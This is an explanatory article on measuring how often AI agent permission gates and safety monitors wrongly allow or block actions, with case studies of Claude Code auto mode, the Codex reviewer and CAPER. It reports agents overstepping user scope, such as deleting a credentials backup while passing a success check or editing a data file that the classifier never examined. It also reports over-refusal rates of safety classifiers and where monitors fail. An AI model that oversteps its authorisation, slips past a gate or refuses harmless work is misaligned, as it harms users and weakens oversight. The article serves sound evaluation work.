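# Measuring how often AI safety monitors and permission systems get it wrong

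## What counts as an error of the safety layer

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act as well as write. A coding agent runs shell commands and edits files, while an office agent may send email, issue refunds or change database records. The model proposes a step, called an action. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Because some actions do irreversible damage, developers surround the agent with a safety layer, which is everything outside the agent that can stop or report what it does. The safety layer lets some dangerous actions through and stops some harmless ones, and anyone who relies on it needs to know how often it makes each mistake.

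One kind of safety layer, the permission gate, examines a proposed action before it runs and either allows or blocks it. Claude Code's auto mode is one example. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe another, built for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and a second model, the reviewer, rules on actions that would reach outside it. Because the main agent's job is to finish the task, it is pushed to treat an approval step as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

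A monitor is a model or program that reads the agent's record, during the work or afterwards, and flags what looks suspicious. A monitor that reads only finished sessions cannot undo what happened, but an analyst can use its flags to decide where to look. The safety layer can also include a human approver, who clicks yes or no while the agent waits.

### Four outcomes, two rates

An action is either dangerous or harmless, and the safety layer either allows or blocks it (a monitor ignores or flags it), so there are four possible outcomes.

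| | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous action** | False allow (a miss) | Correct block |
| **Harmless action** | Correct allow | False deny (a false alarm) |

The false-allow rate, also called the miss rate or false-negative rate, is the number of dangerous actions allowed divided by the total number of dangerous actions. The false-deny rate, or false-positive rate, is the number of harmless actions blocked divided by the total number of harmless actions. Each rate uses only one row of the table.

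*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three widely used coding agents on operations tasks, such as clearing out old files, with deliberately loose instructions, and recorded each action that reached the product's gate. Codex's gate approved 78 of the 84 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, a false-allow rate of 93%. It blocked 12 of the 116 authorised actions, a false-deny rate of 10%.

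An approval rate doesn't show how often a reviewer is wrong. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use, Trębacz and colleagues show 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. The reviewer therefore approved about 99% of what it saw, and 99.93% of all actions went ahead. Both figures would be the same whether the reviewer made no mistakes or missed every dangerous action and blocked seven harmless ones.

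The "blocked" column can also include actions that the gate never judged. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, as a reviewer, and the software blocked the action whenever it could not parse the model's answer. With one answer format, the reviewer let through none of 80 forbidden operations, a false-allow rate of zero. But 58 of those blocks came from unparseable answers and only 22 from denials, and only 10 of 80 lawful operations got through. When the researchers forced the model to answer in a valid format, it still let through no forbidden operations, and the number of lawful operations completed rose to 71 of 80. An evaluation should therefore count unparseable answers separately from denials.

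### Trading one error for the other

Many gates and monitors score each action for how dangerous it looks and block those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces false allows (dangerous actions that get through) but increases false denies (harmless actions that are blocked). Some systems, such as the one in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), score safety instead, so raising the threshold produces more alarms. Each threshold setting is called an operating point and has its own false-allow and false-deny rates. A false-allow rate is nearly useless without the false-deny rate at the same setting, because a gate can reach zero false allows by blocking everything.

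The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all the operating points on a square. The horizontal axis is the false-deny rate, and the vertical axis is the share of dangerous actions blocked, which is 100% minus the false-allow rate. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the gate allows everything, to the top right, where it blocks everything. A perfect gate would reach the top left corner. A gate that blocked at random would stay on the diagonal between the two ends, because it would block dangerous and harmless actions equally often. The more the curve bows towards the top left, the better the gate separates dangerous actions from harmless ones. The curve is often summarised by the area under it (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a random gate and 1 for a perfect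 one.

By this standard, the Codex gate did badly on the loosely worded tasks. It blocked 7% of the unauthorised actions and 10% of the authorised ones, which puts it slightly below the diagonal. The samples were small, and Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the block rates for authorised and unauthorised actions in any of the three products.

Changing a gate's threshold trades misses against false denials, so a drop in misses alone doesn't show that the gate is better. When the same researchers replaced the model behind one gate with a stronger one, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24 because the gate had become stricter. The new model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the gate's second stage, and the product blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On another set of 224 authorised actions, false denials rose from 23 to 134.

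A fair comparison holds one error fixed and looks at the other. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tried to predict when an agent, under pressure from another agent, was about to leak a secret. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, caught 82% of the leaking calls at a threshold set to flag 5% of benign ones. A text monitor with no training on such cases caught 26% at a similar flag rate. (A simple text classifier trained on the same calls came close to the probe, so most of that gap is due to training.)

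### When danger is rare, most blocks are wrong

The base rate is the share of all actions that are dangerous before the safety layer acts. Precision is the share of blocked actions that really were dangerous. The base rate does not affect either error rate, but it strongly affects precision and therefore what an operator sees from day to day.

In an invented example, an agent proposes a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous, so the base rate is 0.01%. The gate misses 10% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 90 dangerous actions and lets 10 through, and it also blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions. Of the 10,089 blocks, 90 are correct, a precision of 0.9%.

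Catching the ten dangerous actions the gate missed would raise precision only to about 1%. For half the blocks to be correct, the false-deny rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one harmless action in 11,000. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here, because a gate that allowed every action would score 99.99%, higher than this gate's 99.0%. Whether catching 90 dangerous actions justifies 10,000 false denials depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

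The general formula is:

precision = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × d)

where b is the base rate, c the share of dangerous actions caught and d the false-deny rate.

Published tests rarely resemble the invented case. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of monitors that look for compromised or otherwise abnormal agent behaviour, such as that of an agent redirected by an attacker's planted text. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One detector they trained had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. These figures imply that the detector flagged attacked sessions at about four times the rate of clean ones, so at the same threshold it would have a precision of about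 80% on a test set split evenly between the two.

Precision also depends on the choice of harmless cases. When Abbasi and colleagues varied the share of harmless sessions that resemble attacks, precision at the 2% attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream monitors fell on safe records. Those percentages also depend on the study's mix of records and could be much higher where dangerous records are rarer.

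### Why task success cannot reveal these errors

Benchmarks for coding agents mostly measure whether the agent completed the task, but an agent can complete a task and still do serious damage. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to tidy a folder that held some junk, two project files and a backup with the only copy of the production credentials. In one run, Claude Code deleted every file and still passed the success check because the junk was gone. *SNARE* (2026), a related benchmark, found unauthorised actions of this kind in 19.5% of runs on harmless requests.

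An agent that breaks down early can look safe because it never reached the step where it could have leaked anything, as Baek, Noh and colleagues point out in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a joint study by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. They mark a safety criterion "not applicable" in such runs and track how often that happens.

A fall in task success after someone tightens the rules measures friction, but it does not show that the blocks were wrong. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve agents under the same strict security policy. One lost 18.3 percentage points of task success and another only 7.1, so the loss depends on the agent as well as the policy. Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the policy because they required something it forbade.

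Even a direct count of harm mixes the agent's behavior with the gate's errors, because harm per action is the rate of dangerous attempts multiplied by the false-allow rate. Suppose a careful agent attempts something dangerous in 1% of its actions, and its gate misses half of those attempts. It does harm in 0.5% of its actions. A reckless agent that attempts something dangerous in 5% of its actions, behind a gate that misses 10% of those attempts, also does harm in 0.5%. If the gates were swapped and their miss rates stayed the same, the careful agent would do harm in 0.1% of its actions and the reckless one in 2.5%.

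A test can't measure a gate's miss rate if it contains no harmful actions for the gate to catch. When Yang and colleagues reran their tasks with the user's permissions spelled out, the agents proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. That is good news about the agents, but the researchers note that these runs cannot measure the gates' miss rates.

### Commands, sessions and incidents

The rates so far count single actions, such as one command or tool call. An evaluator can also count sessions (everything an agent does in one sitting or on one task) or incidents (actual or attempted harms, each of which may take several actions). The rates depend heavily on which unit the evaluator counts.

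If a gate wrongly denies 1% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, then a session of 100 harmless actions has a 63% chance of at least one false denial (1 − 0.99^100). Raghav set the probe's threshold to flag only 5% of benign calls, yet halting the agent at any alarm would have stopped most benign episodes. Real errors may not be independent, though, and could cluster in a few sessions. The per-call rate doesn't show how much they cluster, so an evaluator who wants the per-session rate has to count the sessions that contain a false alarm.

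Counting by session instead of by action has the opposite effect on misses, making them look rarer. Suppose a session contains four dangerous actions and the gate has a one-half chance of missing each. If the errors are independent, all four get through only 6% of the time, so the gate catches something in 94% of sessions. Yet in half of all such sessions, the first dangerous action has already run. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer for Codex denied 90.3% of individual synthetic cases of an agent overstepping. It scored 96.1% on another test, where rejecting any action in a whole record counts as a catch. Because the tests count catches differently, the gap does not show which threat is easier to stop. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that steps can be harmless individually but harmful together, in which case counting by action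 finds no error.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports rates in several units that cannot be converted into one another. The gate blocked 89% of dangerous commands in an experiment. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions that a safety pipeline had already flagged. About 10% of one customer's sessions included a denial.

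Two per-action error rates can still differ in which actions they count. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that one gate let through 70.3% of the dangerous actions it examined. The end-to-end rate, which also counts dangerous actions that never reached the gate, was 81.0%. The difference comes from incomplete coverage, where coverage is the share of dangerous actions that reach the gate or monitor.

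### "Dangerous" needs a written rule

Counting errors requires knowing which actions were dangerous, and it is seldom possible to tell from the command alone. An agent with authority to issue a refund may do so until a manager withdraws that authority. Jing and colleagues built their test on such contrasts. Each of fifty operations appears in four contexts, two where it is permitted and two where it is forbidden. Only the evidence of permission changes, so a reviewer that always allows or always blocks gets half of the cases wrong.

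The rule has to specify what the user authorised. Qu and colleagues count an action as overstepping if the request permits it neither explicitly nor implicitly, and the action either changes something or reads from a predefined list of sensitive places. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a stricter reading for the company's own gate, which treats anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" does not permit deleting a whole batch of them.

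Leaving the rule unwritten distorts the measured rates. Yang and colleagues rechecked the 143 actions that their answer key marked as out of bounds and found that 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the tools' output. For example, nothing available to the gates showed that the user wanted only their own files deleted. Adding the rules to the request cut miss rates on the same recorded actions from 67–92% to 8–26% and also reduced false denials. The added rules came from the answer key, so this is close to a best case. Still, missing information accounted for a large part of what looked like bad judgement by the gates.

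However, telling the agent the rule changes how it behaves in the test. When Qu and colleagues removed the statement of permitted scope from otherwise identical prompts, Claude Code's rate of overstepping rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. So the tester needs to give a full written rule to whoever labels the actions, and decide separately how much of it to show the agent and the gate. A published error rate should come with the full rule and a statement of how much of it the agent and the gate were shown.

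Specific wording leaves graders less room to disagree. Baek and colleagues have their graders check whether any email disclosed an API key (a password for software), because "sensitive information" leaves too much to opinion. Some disagreement remains even with a shared guideline. The three security experts who used one to label the 200 contexts for Jing and colleagues agreed unanimously on 186. The other 14 are 7% of the set, so a gate's true miss rate of 2% is hard to measure against these labels until someone settles the disputed cases.

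## How one permission gate was measured

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running most commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic built auto mode to take over the routine decisions. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of dangerous actions, and a month later outside researchers reported that it missed 81%.

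### Which actions the classifier examines

Auto mode sorts each tool call into one of three tiers before it runs. Tier 1 covers tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and code search, plus whatever the user has put on an always-allow list. Tier 2 covers writes and edits to files inside the project directory. Auto mode allows calls in both tiers without further checks. Tier 3 covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file operations elsewhere on the machine. A classifier, which is a separate language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time of the tests), decides whether to allow each tier 3 call.

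The always-allow list could leave many actions unchecked. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written their own rules allowing shell commands, and that many of these rules were broad enough to let practically any code run. Auto mode therefore suspends broad rules while it is on, though Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules will never be complete.

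When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer approach. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user. A false denial therefore usually leads to one retry and does not end the session.

### Two stages and a stripped transcript

The classifier works in two stages. Stage 1 is instructed to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word verdict. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, stage 2 receives the same input, reasons step by step and gives the final verdict. Stage 1 allows most actions, so the slower reasoning runs only on the rest.

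Stage 2 reviews only the actions that stage 1 flagged, so it cannot catch any that stage 1 missed. Releasing a flagged action removes a false denial if stage 1 was wrong to flag it, and adds a miss if stage 1 was right.

Both stages follow the same template, which has more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as irreversible deletion, weakening security settings and changing jobs the agent did not create. The classifier checks the action against those rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it.

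The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file might contain planted instructions. As a result, the classifier sometimes cannot determine what a command refers to. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot determine whose job it is or whether the ID came from a real query.

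When Anthropic added the agent's prose and the tool outputs to the classifier's input, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's set of real dangerous actions. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

Later evidence suggests that the value of tool outputs depends on whether the user has stated the permitted scope. Yang and colleagues ran nine models through a checking procedure modelled on the permission gate in Qwen Code, another coding agent. When the request did not state the scope, the pooled miss rate was 58% without tool outputs and 62% with them. When the request stated it, outputs cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. The gain was largest for cancelled jobs, where the miss rate fell from 60% to 4%, because the command contains only a job number and the owner's name appears in an earlier query. Yang and colleagues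 did not put hostile text into the outputs, so the study does not measure the risk that Anthropic was guarding against.

The design has also changed since March, so the March figures describe an earlier version. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation from late November 2026, the classifier now also reads the project's standing instructions to the agent. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the software checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier.

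### Anthropic's three test sets

Anthropic tested the gate on three sets of actions, one for false denials and two for misses.

| Test set | Cases | Error counted | Stage 1 alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by employees | 10,000 | False denials | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data theft | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

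Stage 1 alone would have stopped about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls. Stage 2 released all but about 40 of these, or roughly 95% of the false alarms it received. It also released about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the data thefts that stage 1 had caught. So stage 2 separates harmless actions from dangerous ones, but imperfectly. Whether about 810 fewer interruptions justify the extra misses depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

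The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic employees' actual use of Claude Code, so they are realistic for one company's engineers, who may not work like other users. Anthropic does not say how it established that the blocked calls were harmless. If it counted every block as an error, the 0.4% false-deny rate is slightly too high. Anthropic also does not say whether the sample includes file reads and project edits, which the classifier never examines. If half the calls were file reads or project edits, the classifier's false-deny rate on the calls it did examine would be 0.8%.

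In the 52 overeager actions, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had approved. They came from sessions where an employee refused the action or it was flagged later. The set is small because each case needed a real agent to attempt something dangerous and a person to capture and label it. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to miss the same routine-looking commands that people miss, the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

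Anthropic also used this set during development. It adjusted stage 1 to catch more of these actions, and it compared the possible inputs to the classifier on them. They are therefore not a held-out set, meaning one that the people tuning the system never see, and the measured rates probably flatter the gate. Then there is the size of the sample: 17% of 52 is about nine misses, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 8% to 30%. (The 6.6% for stage 1 works out at 3.4 actions, so it cannot be a simple count from one pass over the 52 cases.)

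For the third set, Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send data where it should not go, such as posting sensitive data to a website, pushing code to an untrusted repository or hiding credentials in a web address. Many were disguised. Generating cases provides a large sample, but these all involve one kind of danger, and the frequency of each variety reflects the generator rather than real use. Pooling them with the real dangerous actions would give a miss rate of about 6%, because the synthetic cases outnumber the real ones by nineteen to one.

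Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but its account of the failures is more informative than the rate. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, that the command would overwrite history or delete something, but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), the classifier treated that as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the shared server. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of something similar as permission for a new action.

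The change between stages fits this account. Stage 1, which blocks on suspicion, missed few of the overeager actions. Stage 2 can look for reasons to allow an action, and a long session with a cooperative user contains many remarks it could mistake for approval. Data theft cases contain fewer such remarks, which may be why stage 2 added fewer misses there.

When the risk is modest, the Codex gate can approve an action even though it has rated it as poorly authorised. In one run by Yang and colleagues, with the user's rules fully stated, it gave that rating to 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions but still approved 16 of the 76. In nearly all of those 16, its written rationale mentioned that the action was reversible or small in scale. Claude Code's classifier failed differently, identifying the danger but misjudging whether the user had consented.

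In March, Anthropic had not found a way to reword the classifier's instructions that fixed the consent problem without doing more harm than good. The November documentation has a stricter rule. An approval must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" is no longer enough.

### An outside stress test

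Ji and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, tested the gate on 128 requests whose limits were deliberately unclear. The requests covered four chores: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. For each chore, they combined four levels of vagueness, four levels of target breadth and two levels of risk. In the vaguest job requests, a user remarks that a stale job "could use attention". The broadest ones cover a range of ticket numbers and leave out the word "my", so other people's jobs might match too.

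For every request, a fixed rule defined the permitted targets as those that matched the ticket, the owner and the environment (development or production). An action that touched any other target counted as dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then carried out the requests in auto mode, inside isolated containers with imitation command-line tools. The researchers extracted all 253 actions that changed something.

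| | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous action** | 115 | 27 |
| **Harmless action** | 89 | 22 |

The gate missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%). Another model, Claude Opus, assigned the labels using the fixed rule. A human checked 50 of them and agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would change the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points, so careless labelling does not explain the result. However, the human and the model applied the same rule, so their agreement is not evidence that the rule was fair.

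The gate was stricter when the targets were in a high-risk environment than when they were in a low-risk one. Misses fell from 88% to 75%, while false denials rose from 9% to 35%. The gate also missed 94% of dangerous actions when the request named a single target, compared with 78% for the broadest requests, though part of that difference comes from the mix of chores. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier was reacting to how alarming a command looked instead of checking whether the user had authorised its target. That would be unsurprising, since the classifier could not read the query results that showed who owned what.

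Comparing whole tasks is a much less informative way to measure the gate. The same agent safely completed 29.7% of tasks with no gate and 32.8% with auto mode on. The blocks prevented some damage but also stopped some legitimate work, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

### Splitting the 81%

A dangerous action can get past a gate in two ways: the gate never examines it, or examines it and allows it. Of the 142 dangerous actions, 51 were project file edits, which auto mode exempts. The other 91 reached the classifier, which blocked 27 and allowed 64. So:

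share stopped = coverage × share caught = 91/142 × 27/91 = 64% × 30% = 19%

The end-to-end miss rate is the remaining 81%. Counting only the actions that the classifier examined, it is 64 out of 91, or 70%.

In this test, the classifier's errors were a bigger weakness than the exemption for edits. Sending every edit to the existing classifier would lower the miss rate only to about 70%, assuming it judged edits as well as it judged commands. A perfect classifier with the same exemption would lower the miss rate to 36%, because it would still miss the 51 edits among the dangerous actions.

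Exempting edits from the classifier also lowers the false-deny rate. Auto mode let through 42 harmless edits that the classifier had no chance to block, and excluding them from the calculation raises the rate from 20% to 32%. Like a looser threshold, an exemption reduces false denials but lets through more actions that should be blocked.

The counts that Ji and colleagues give for each chore show that coverage varied enormously.

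| Chore | Dangerous actions | Reached classifier | Blocked | Coverage | Caught, of those reached | Missed end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 35 | 6 | 42% | 17% | 93% |
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 30 | 15 | 94% | 50% | 53% |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 22 | 5 | 100% | 23% | 77% |
| Restarting services | 4 | 4 | 1 | 100% | 25% | 75% |
| **All** | **142** | **91** | **27** | **64%** | **30%** | **81%** |

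Deleting stored files accounts for 49 of the 51 exempt edits. In the test environment, a data file in the project directory listed the stored files. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting one, it edited the data file directly to remove the entry. The researchers stress that the agent was using the nearest tool that worked, not trying to evade the gate. Without this task, coverage would be 97% and the end-to-end miss rate 64%. The 64% coverage figure is therefore specific to this agent and environment, and an agent with a working delete command might have sent far more of its actions through the classifier.

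The same substitution can distort a count of actions. Ji and colleagues describe two ways to get rid of someone else's job. The gate blocks a command that cancels the job but allows an edit that removes it from the list. If an agent tries the command and then the edit, the count is one catch and one miss, a 50% miss rate, even though the job is gone.

### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

Part of the gap arises because the two teams included different things in the system they measured. Anthropic's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the classifier lets through, so the closest match in the outside test is 70%, not 81%. This difference accounts for 11 of the 64 percentage points between the two results.

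The cases also differ. Anthropic's 52 actions were accidents in ordinary work that someone had noticed. Ji and colleagues built situations in which permitted and forbidden targets sat side by side with nearly identical names, and they tested only for overstepping the user's scope. They describe their result as a sign of how much the workload matters and do not claim that Anthropic's figure is wrong.

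The two tests also labeled actions differently. An action usually entered Anthropic's set because someone had objected to it. In the outside test, an action counted as dangerous if it broke a rule about owners and environments, which the user's request seldom stated in full. The scope experiment by Yang and colleagues used the same 128 tasks. When the requests stated the rule, a newer version of Claude Code's gate missed 2 of 24 out-of-scope actions instead of 16. A large part of the outside test's miss rate is therefore probably due to limits that the requests left unstated.

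Unclear requests only partly excuse the misses, because Anthropic's rule treats the agent's guesses as unauthorised. Under that rule, the gate should block when a request is unclear, so the misses still count as misses. But some actions in the "harmless" row would also be unauthorised, because the agent was guessing, even though it guessed right. Relabelling the test by this rule could turn some false denials into correct blocks and some correct allows into misses.

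Yang and colleagues also ran the 128 tasks on a more recent version of the software, with a newer agent and a newer classifier. In the first run, the gate missed 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions that reached it (54%) and blocked 19 of the 52 authorised ones (37%). The comparable figures for the earlier version are 70% and 32%. When the same 24 actions were resubmitted under the same requests, the gate missed 10 on one occasion and 16 on another. Because the results vary this much between runs, the fall from 70% to 54% is weak evidence that the gate improved.

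Qu and colleagues report a 17.1% rate of overstepping for Claude Code, which is easy to confuse with the 17% miss rate Anthropic reports for its gate.

### Does version control make up for the exempt edits?

Anthropic says it exempts project edits because checking each one would slow down routine coding and because the edits are "reviewable via version control". Version control software such as git keeps earlier versions of a project's files, so a developer can see what changed and undo it. Being able to review edits later is a good reason to exempt ordinary source code, because a bad edit does nothing until someone runs or releases the program, and a reviewer has a chance to catch it first.

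Git is a weaker safeguard for some files. It can restore only versions that someone has committed, so if the agent overwrites a file that was never committed, there may be no earlier version to restore. Some files also control things outside the project. For example, if a running service reads a list of jobs and stops any job removed from it, putting the entry back does not recover the lost work. Ji and colleagues name configuration management, infrastructure defined in code and data pipelines as places where this could happen.

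Review also requires someone to be present, and auto mode exists so that people can leave the agent alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on filesystems built for agents, lists a user's complaint that Claude Code repeatedly edited infrastructure files despite more than thirty pages of project rules and a requirement to ask first. Another user reported that it deleted the specification it was working from. Version control might have let the users undo these changes, but it would not have prevented them. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often such changes happen.

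The test environment also makes the problem look worse than it often is, because it counted deleting a line from a data file as deleting the stored object. In a real cloud service, the object would usually survive until a command or automatic process applied the change, and a command would go to the classifier. The November documentation describes several checks at that later point. By default, the gate blocks commits and pushes that would leak secrets once they run, as well as infrastructure changes to protected systems. It also now examines edits to certain sensitive files, including the agent's own settings and the scripts that run when a terminal opens. Edits to ordinary data files in the project are still exempt, so a service that acts directly on such a file remains exposed.

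Even if reviewers had used version control to find and reverse all 51 dangerous edits before they did any harm, the 64 dangerous actions that the classifier approved would still have gone through, which is 45% of the total. An evaluator may reasonably count later review as part of the safety layer, but must then measure how often reviewers catch a bad edit in time, and Anthropic gives no figure for that. The 70% figure is the useful one for improving the classifier. Someone deciding whether to leave the agent alone with similar files should start from 81%, and move towards 45% only with evidence that reviews happen and catch bad edits in time.

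## Measuring harmless actions that are wrongly blocked

Testers can measure false denials in two main ways. They can sample real traffic and check every action the gate blocked, which shows how often it wrongly blocks people's actions in practice. They can also test whether the gate distinguishes harmless actions from dangerous ones by building matched pairs, each consisting of a dangerous task and a harmless task that look alike to the gate. A gate can do very well on real traffic and still fail on the pairs.

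### Checking the blocks in real traffic

False denials are easier to find in traffic than misses, because they are all among the blocked actions and most gates block little. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, only seven were blocked, so a person could check them all. When dangerous actions are rare, the total number of actions can stand in for the number of harmless ones as the denominator of the false-deny rate. The tester still has to choose which actions to count. If all seven denials were wrong, the false-deny rate would be about 1% of the 720 actions that reached the reviewer, or 0.07% of all 10,000.

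Published rates often rely on a shortcut, such as treating a user's approval as proof that an action was harmless. Trębacz and colleagues compared the Codex reviewer's decisions with those of users and report that it approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox. If user approval does prove harmlessness, the false-deny rate is 0.9%. But the researchers warn that users approve commands they don't fully understand, so some of those denials may have been right.

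Checking each denial can change the measured false-deny rate a lot. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports 11 denials in a test of 54 harmless tasks. Five came from errors in the researchers' own model of the sandbox, which treated read-only commands as writes. Excluding those five denials cut the false-deny rate from 20% to 11%. The other six occurred because the policy gate and the sandbox had different lists of writable folders, so the sandbox refused tasks that the gate had allowed. The gate itself made no false denials, so loosening it would not have helped.

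### Over-refusal by safety classifiers

Researchers who study chatbots call the same error over-refusal. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the first version refused 0.38% of production traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured a successor by shadow deployment, in which the classifier runs on live traffic and records its verdicts without acting on them. The successor flagged 0.05% of traffic. That figure includes correct flags, so the share of traffic wrongly flagged was at most 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which is reasonable only because nearly all traffic is harmless.

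Claude Fable 5 has much broader safeguards, which hand some requests to a weaker model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that these safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. That figure counts sessions and includes correct triggers, so it isn't a false-deny rate. Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology questions at launch, knowing that most people asking them had good reasons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. If the requests it now lets through are harmless, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks were false alarms. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content, but it gives no miss rate for either version, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from better telling harmful requests from harmless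 ones and how much came from blocking less.

Over-refusal rates from benchmarks vary even more, because they depend on which harmless prompts the tester picks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a safeguard prompt that primes a model to refuse. With it, the model failed to answer 39% of 100 harmless prompts matched to harmful ones, and 86% of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful. The model refused 8% of the matched prompts without any safeguard, so the safeguard accounts for about 31 of the 39 points. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) likewise found consistently higher over-refusal on XSTest, another set of suspicious-looking prompts, than on prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of ordinary conversations.

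Graders introduce errors too. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) used a model to judge whether each response was a refusal, and counted any verdict its software couldn't parse as a non-refusal. Refusals with unparseable verdicts are therefore missed, which makes over-refusal look rarer than it is.

### Holding everything else constant

Most real traffic is easy to judge, so a gate that allows every file listing and test run will have a low false-deny rate even if it can't recognise a dangerous command. Matched pairs remove these easy cases by showing the gate two actions that differ only in the fact that makes one of them dangerous.

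Suppose a gate receives identical input for both halves of a pair and blocks that input with probability p. The chance that it blocks the dangerous task and allows the harmless twin is p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. Making the gate stricter raises p equally for dangerous tasks and their twins, so the gate moves along the diagonal of the ROC plot.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove build artifacts and recompile. The agent proposes "make clean && make", which follows instructions in a project file called a Makefile. Those instructions delete only the build folder in one project but delete the source code and its history in another, so nobody can tell from the command alone whether it is safe.

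Before judging a command, the CAPER gate takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network off, and records what files it changed, what credentials it read and what connections it attempted. A second model, the approver, reads a short report of these effects along with the user's task and the dialogue so far. If the approver allows the command, CAPER keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

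### The CAPER experiment

To test the gate, Wu and colleagues built YoloFS-Ext from 13 small projects that came with the paper *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In each task, the user asks for a routine job, such as deploying the project, and names the tool to run. Each task has a harmless version, in which the tool only does the job, and a dangerous version, in which it also deletes or overwrites a file the user never mentioned. The researchers packaged the tools as readable scripts, Makefiles, chains of scripts, or compiled programs with their source code removed.

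The method produced 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless twin. The two tasks in a pair have the same request, command and files, except for the tool's code. Because the twin is harmless by design, blocking its command is always a false denial, and nobody has to judge what the user meant. The researchers also ran every tool to confirm that the dangerous ones did damage and the harmless ones did none.

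They then varied what the approver could see.

| What the approver sees | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | – |
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
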